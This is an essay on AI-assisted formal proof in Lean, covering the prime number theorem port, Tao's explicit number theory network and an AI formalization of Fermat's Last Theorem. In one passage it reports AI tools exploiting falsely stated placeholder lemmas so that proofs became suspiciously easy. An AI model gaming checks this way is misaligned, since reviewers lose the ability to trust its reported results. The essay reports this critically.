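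The Borel–Carathéodory theorem did eventually get in. Mathlib's *Borel-Carathéodory theorem* has a short proof that shows what the rewriting achieved. Suppose f is analytic on the disc |z| < R, f(0) = 0, and the real part of f is at most M, where M > 0. Let w = f/(2M − f). Every value of f is at least as close to 0 as to 2M, so |w| ≤ 1. The Schwarz lemma, a standard result about functions from one disc to another, then gives |w(z)| ≤ |z|/R. This means that

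R|f(z)| ≤ |z| · |2M − f(z)| ≤ |z| · (2M + |f(z)|),

and rearranging gives |f(z)| ≤ 2M|z|/(R − |z|).

Math Inc.'s blueprint reaches the same bound by dividing f by z. Items 70 to 112 show that the quotient is analytic and set up the maximum modulus principle, which says that an analytic function on a disc is largest at the edge. The Schwarz lemma makes these items unnecessary. Mathlib also has a more general theorem that doesn't require f(0) = 0 but has an extra term.

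### A logarithm that jumps

Rewriting the blueprint for human readers seems to have introduced a new problem. On 8 January 2026, Irving objected in Rossi's thread to a step called `LogOfAnalyticFunction`, whose proof simply took the logarithm of a function that is never zero. A nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, differing by multiples of 2πi, so choosing one at each point does not necessarily give an analytic function.

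The function f(z) = e^(10z) is never zero, and its logarithm should ideally be 10z. But the standard complex logarithm always has an imaginary part between −π and π, so its value jumps by 2πi near z = 0.314i as z moves up the imaginary axis from 0. The jump is inside the unit disc, where the proof takes place.

Irving's solution was to find a function g whose derivative is f′/f, choose its constant correctly, and show that e^g = f. Mathlib already had the result needed to construct g. Irving also thought another of the blueprint's lemmas was unnecessary, because Mathlib already had a definition for the value the lemma supplied.

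This gap cannot have been in Gauss's Lean proof, because Lean would have rejected it. One of Math Inc.'s lemmas is called `I_is_antiderivative`, which sounds like the construction Irving wanted. People may have introduced the shortcut when they condensed the argument. Tidying a proof for human readers can remove a necessary step, so the new version has to be checked in Lean again.

A later copy of the blueprint, in Prime Number Theorem And, fixes this by constructing the logarithm of B that the proof needs as an integral of B′/B. A later theorem, `FinalBound`, still takes complex logarithms of both sides of an equation. This is harmless because the proof immediately differentiates the result, and the product rule gives the same equation without logarithms.

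### A better derivative bound

Radziwill's next task shows that rewriting a proof can improve the theorem as well as the code. The proof needs a bound on the derivative f′ in the smaller disc |z| ≤ r, under the same conditions on f as before. The PNT+ blueprint, following Math Inc.'s, had

|f′(z)| ≤ 16MR²/(R − r)³.

On 13 October 2025 Radziwill reported in Kontorovich's thread a proof of

|f′(z)| ≤ 2(R + r)M/(R − r)².

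With R = 2, r = 1 and M = 1, the first bound is 64 and the second is 6. No bound below 4 is possible, because functions close to 2z/(2 + z) satisfy the conditions and have derivatives arbitrarily close to 4.

The blueprint's 64 comes from two wasteful steps. The first writes f′(z) as an integral around a circle halfway between the two discs, then treats every point on the circle as if it were as close to z as the nearest point. This gives 4M(R + r)²/(R − r)³, or 36. The second replaces R + r by the larger but simpler 2R, which turns 36 into 64.

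The difference grows as r approaches R, because the blueprint's formula divides by the cube of R − r and Radziwill's divides by its square. The blueprint later applies the bound with an outer radius of 3/4 and an inner radius of 2/3. With those values, the blueprint's formula gives 15,552 times M and Radziwill's gives 408 times M.

None of this changes the strong prime number theorem as Gauss proved it, because the theorem does not specify its constants, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to calculate them. In January Radziwill had still not submitted the better bound to PNT+, and Preston T had apparently written yet another version. The later copy of the blueprint still has the factor of 16, and it states the preceding lemma, `DerivativeBound`, twice in identical words, so Gauss was not the only source of duplicates.

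### Where the port stands

By late 2026 Mathlib had the Borel–Carathéodory theorem, but the port as a whole looked unfinished. A copy of the *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd* project page from after August 2026 still listed the strong version as an objective. This is fairly weak evidence, since people often forget to update such pages. Interest seems to have faded well before then. On the *PrimeNumberTheorem+* forum, the merge thread stopped in October 2025, and a thread called "Strong PNT" had only two messages by the end of February 2026, compared with 213 in a single thread of tasks on explicit estimates.

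These estimates belong to Tao's Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN), which aims to formalize many papers whose theorems give specific numbers instead of unspecified constants. IEANTN began inside PNT+ and started moving to its own repository in August 2026. Volunteers may have found it more interesting than reproving what Gauss had already proved. That would fit Bessis's argument about incentives better than the sphere packing project did.

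Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, a talk from May, distinguishes four levels of proof quality.

| Level | What it involves | Tao's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | careful curation for reuse, maintenance, broad application and consistent style | Mathlib, Bourbaki's textbooks |
| Publication | careful curation, but for specific applications | PNT+, published papers |
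| Prototype | loose organisation for rapid development | IEANTN, lecture notes |
| Bare proof | no control over structure | none |

A bare proof shows that a theorem is true, or that it can be formalized, but is hard to upstream directly. Tao did not name Gauss, but its code for the strong prime number theorem fits this description best. The code is a little better than the label suggests, because it came with a detailed blueprint and its files were arranged by topic. Its Borel–Carathéodory theorem reached the canonical level only after people replaced the proof.

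Tao does not want everything at the canonical level. Many intermediate results in explicit number theory would be of no interest to Mathlib's maintainers, and they change whenever someone improves a constant, so he thinks the area suits heavier use of AI than he would normally advise. Math Inc. sponsors the network, according to its project page, *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, at IPAM, the mathematics institute in Los Angeles that hosts it.

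## What mathematicians concluded about AI in research

Kontorovich first reacted to Gauss in Poiroux's thread, where he wrote that it showed how close mathematicians were to formalizing far more of their subject, far faster. One reason he wanted this is that Lean's libraries are still too small for him to even state most of the theorems he cares about, as he writes in his September 2025 essay.

### Why Kontorovich wants faster formalization

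Kontorovich thinks the mathematical literature is currently growing at a faster exponential rate than formal libraries. If so, the share of mathematics available in Lean is shrinking even though the libraries are growing. He gives no figures, but if the literature grew 5% a year and the libraries 3%, the share would halve about every 35 years. If AI made the libraries grow faster than the literature, they would eventually catch up, and he could do his research directly in Lean instead of translating finished proofs into it.

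Kontorovich doubts that an AI writing ordinary papers would help him as much as one writing papers with formal proofs. If an AI wrote 100 ordinary papers a day and 99 were correct, he would still have to check all 100 to find the wrong one. People make mistakes too, but readers can often judge human authors' reliability from their writing, such as from how carefully they handle awkward cases. Kontorovich would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, as long as he could understand the formal statements.

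His plan to speed things up is "quasi-autoformalization", in which the Decomposer, Translator, Solver and Conductor work in a loop. When the Solver cannot prove a step, the Conductor determines whether the step was too big, the translation was wrong, or Mathlib already had the result. "Quasi" means a person can step in wherever that is quicker.

Kontorovich tried this on a textbook proof that √2 is irrational, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and ended up with 140 lines of Lean. A Conductor that searched Mathlib would have found `irrational_sqrt_two` and needed only one line. Gauss's code for the strong prime number theorem had the same weakness, since it reproved results already in Mathlib.

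Kontorovich counted Gauss as a success for this scheme and thought that software might eventually take over Lichtman's job as Decomposer too. He guessed that discovering and formalizing a result takes 10 to 100 times as long as discovering it and writing it up normally, and he expected nearly everyone to switch to formalizing once that ratio drops below 1. He thought that, with sustained help from AI, Mathlib could be large enough for many core areas in five to ten years. He discloses in the essay that he sits on the advisory board of the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, so he has some interest in this outcome.

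### Who has to read the formal statements?

When Kontorovich told Szegedy how hard it was to get formal statements right, Szegedy's reply shocked him: "It doesn't matter if the formalized statements and definitions are wrong!" Szegedy argued that mathematicians have always corrected their definitions by using them. For example, they began with open intervals on the line, extended the idea to balls in any space with a distance, and then found that they could define open sets without a distance. He expects people to discover and fix wrong formal statements in the same way if the statements are useful, and he thinks those nobody uses do no harm. On this view, mathematicians don't need to learn Lean.

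Kontorovich illustrates the point with the Archimedean property, which says that for every real ε > 0 there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. The obvious way to write this in Lean allows N = 0. Mathlib defines 1/0 to be 0, which saves users from proving that a denominator is nonzero every time they divide. So N = 0 works for every ε, and the theorem has a trivial proof that doesn't show that 1/N gets small as N grows.

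Suppose somebody uses this theorem to prove that 1/n tends to 0. They need 1/n ≤ 1/N whenever n ≥ N, but this is false when N = 0. They get stuck and discover that the theorem should have required N > 0, just as Szegedy predicts. Kontorovich still feels personally responsible for every formal statement he uses, however it was produced, because other mistakes are much less obvious.

Another example in the essay better supports Kontorovich. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. If that value had been 0, the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeros are, would have been false in Lean only because of this requirement. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who formalized the function, worked out that the value is not 0. Szegedy's argument doesn't help much here, because there may be no later theorem to expose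 a mistake in the final result.

A real case occurred in January 2026 in IEANTN, Tao's project on explicit estimates. GitHub's Copilot drafted a Lean version of an inequality, Tao approved it, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, quickly proved it. But as Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the statement used natural-number division, as in Rute's toy example, so Lean evaluated 3/2 as 1 and n^(3/2) as n. For n = 10,000, that gives 10,000 instead of a million. After a contributor pointed out the error, Tao accepted a corrected statement, removed the proof and opened a new task to prove the inequality he had intended.

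Kontorovich could point out that the statement had passed Lean's checks and looked right to Tao, who blamed himself for not reviewing it carefully enough. Tao also noted that an AI tool may not flag a lemma that a person might find suspiciously easy. Szegedy could answer that Tao called the mistake a minor delay and expected it to come out once somebody needed the lemma, provided the final theorems were stated correctly. That expectation was never tested, because the contributor found the mistake before anyone needed the lemma.

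IEANTN later produced stronger evidence for Kontorovich's view. The project includes many published results not yet proved in Lean, each with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Some of these results were stated incorrectly, which made them false, and anything can be proved from a false statement. Tao reports in his May 2026 slides that AI tools often exploited this. Reviewers usually noticed at once that a proof was too easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when difficult later results also became mysteriously easy.

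Szegedy's argument assumes that a bad lemma will cause trouble when somebody uses it, but a false assumption can instead make the next proof succeed. AI tools were good at finding counterexamples to false statements, but Tao says their sweeps of the whole project were far from comprehensive.

Checking the final statement can be quick. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 1,076-line Lean file, written by AI, that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his blog Xena, that he confirmed what it proved in under five minutes. He could do so because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, whose definitions he trusted. Meeting Kontorovich's standard would take far more work for a theorem that needs hundreds of new definitions.

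### Explicit and implicit goals

Tao was mainly concerned about what a project loses when AI reaches the project's stated goal. Two days after Math Inc.'s announcement, he wrote in Kontorovich's thread about merging the projects that PNT+ had an explicit goal, to formalize versions of the prime number theorem. It also had implicit goals about how the proof should be organised and how people should arrive at it, and Gauss had met only the explicit one.

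By May 2026 Tao was applying this distinction to mathematics as a whole. Stanford's programme (2026) lists his keynote, "New mathematical workflows", on 2 May at a symposium on the future of mathematics. The fullest account of the talk is an anonymous transcript, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) confirms the transcript's main ideas and reports that Lichtman co-organised the symposium and that OpenAI was one of its sponsors.

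According to the transcript, Tao argued that people who prove a theorem usually also learn which steps were hard, connect the proof to earlier work, find new questions and become better mathematicians. An AI can produce the proof without any of this. One of his examples was a correct AI solution, of about ten pages, to a problem posed by Paul Erdős. One of its key lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a standard result about primes, which the AI proved without naming. A human author would have cited the theorem instead of proving it, but a reader of the AI's solution might mistake this step for the main part of the argument.

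Tao separated two kinds of formalization. In "merely true" formalization, people only want to know that a theorem holds, and he thought AI tools were already good enough for this. In multi-objective formalization, people also want code that others can read, reuse and combine with existing work. He thought people still had to direct these projects and give AI only narrow tasks.

Lean contributors have considered giving AI-written code its own library. In *sloplib*, Buzzard (2026) asked what exactly would be wrong with letting AI write the theory he needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, even if the proofs were ten times too long. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, discusses Morrison and Commelin's "merely true" proposal to send AI contributions to a separate library, which would spare Mathlib's reviewers the extra work.

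To explain what he calls the incentive gap, Tao asked his audience to imagine that an AI had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, in a million lines of tangled code. Mathematicians would then know that the classification was true. But because they reward whoever does something first, fewer would volunteer to write a version that people could understand. Those who did would be tempted to copy from the AI's code.

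An audience member objected that the first proof of Szemerédi's theorem was complicated and opaque, and that mathematicians celebrated the clearer proofs that followed. Tao agreed, and thought an incomprehensible AI proof might inspire better ones too. But he worried that if AI produces 10 or 100 such results, there may not be enough people able to explain them.

He had some evidence for this. A website that tracks Erdős's problems used to have one or two AI contributions awaiting assessment, and by the time of the talk it had 20. Some authors said they had no time to check their own proofs. The evidence from formalization is more mixed. The sphere packing team kept working after Gauss finished its theorem, but the effort to bring Gauss's proof into PNT+ seems to have stalled.

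Tao raised a related concern in September 2026, writing that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. PNT+ and the sphere packing project had instead published their plans and unfinished tasks so that volunteers could help.

### AI catches up with IEANTN

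IEANTN was a good place to use AI because it has few implicit goals. IPAM describes the project as prioritizing automation, scale and modularity over elegance and understanding. Tao wants to link many papers in a "living spreadsheet", so that when someone improves one constant, AI can update the results that depend on it.

On 21 June 2026 Tao posted that AI had been finishing almost every IEANTN task within hours, according to the online article *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*. Only weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks for similar tasks. But the AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and the bottleneck was now the people who had to read and organise them.

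The same article describes an expert's review of an algebraic geometry theorem that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had formalized. At one point the agent should have shown that two quantities, A and B, are equal. It proved only that B is zero whenever A is, which was enough for this theorem but much less useful for anything else.

Tao has been open about the tools' failures, including in his own project, which makes his report of their speed easier to believe. Math Inc. sponsors IEANTN, which might incline him to be generous about them. He also discussed AI and mathematics with OpenAI's chief research officer at IPAM in March (OpenAI, 2026), and Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia, has criticised him for endorsing that company.

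### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2025 Rute doubted that Math Inc.'s approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem as things stood. He joked that Lichtman would have to learn the proof, since Gauss needed somebody who understood the argument well enough to break it into small steps.

In June 2026, Buzzard, who had said he would be "elated" if the company beat him to the theorem, changed his mind about what was possible. An employee of OpenAI had used its Sol model to formalize a counterexample to a claim of Erdős. Sol wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million. Sol also proved hard theorems in global class field theory, a part of number theory whose formalization had seemed like a fantasy to Buzzard a year earlier.

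On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's report, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, many Claude agents worked from 7 to 17 August and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. They averaged over a million lines a day, roughly a thousand times the daily average for the strong prime number theorem, although about a fifth of the code was generated boilerplate. People wrote one line of Lean, which stated the goal, and occasionally commented on priorities.

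The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements and their dependencies. Researchers at Columbia University helped build it. DAPLab (2026), also at Columbia, reports that earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of the project and duplicated work. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls the platform the only difference between failure and success. But the successful run also used new software for managing the agents, so it's hard to know how much the graph mattered.

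Software had now done all four jobs in Kontorovich's scheme, less than a year after he suggested it might. Rute's doubt was still reasonable, because it concerned an approach in which a mathematician did the decomposing, whereas Anthropic's agents did that themselves.

They still relied on human work. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of the proof, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier one, flt-regular. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard notes that the new argument covers only prime exponents of at least 17. The theorem was already available for the smaller odd primes from the human-written flt-regular.

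The run also bears on the argument between Kontorovich and Szegedy. Agents reviewed each other's statements and caught several false ones, but they missed some at first. One agent approved a lemma by inferring F = G from rF = rG, where F and G are maps into an object whose points can be added, such as an elliptic curve. The inference can fail because these objects can have nonzero points P with rP = 0, so F could be G + P. Another agent objected about 90 minutes before the proof was finished.

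Such mistakes could waste time but could not make the theorem false, because the finished proof has no placeholders. Szegedy was therefore largely right about the intermediate lemmas. Kontorovich's concern still applies to the final statement, but here that was a single line, and a checking tool confirmed that it matches Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Buzzard congratulated Anthropic, and compiled and checked the code himself. He wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the proof, since he was already 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was correct. He was excited that AI might soon formalize new research as it appears and expose gaps in the literature. He has an interest in how people see the result because he has a £1 million grant to formalize the theorem over five years. The Next Web estimates that Anthropic's run would have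 cost $300,000 at list prices for the text the model produced.

The grant also commits Buzzard to adding basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a guide. So he still has good reasons to continue, unlike a volunteer who mainly wanted to be first.

Buzzard's 2025 doubt about definitions was only partly answered. The agents developed large areas of number theory that Mathlib lacked, so they can clearly write definitions that support a deep proof. In a comment for the announcement, reproduced in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar (2026), Buzzard called such AI work "robust enough to be built upon". But he had asked about definitions in Mathlib's style, and Anthropic concedes that the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept".

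Mathlib's maintainers would struggle to accept the code. According to The Next Web, they do not accept AI reviews, and more than 600 contributions were already in the review queue. The code also takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib. Kontorovich had said that libraries need polished, maintainable code to grow, and by that measure AI had not yet had the effect he wanted. Mathlib grew from roughly 2 million lines to 2.3 million between his essay and Buzzard's post the following summer.
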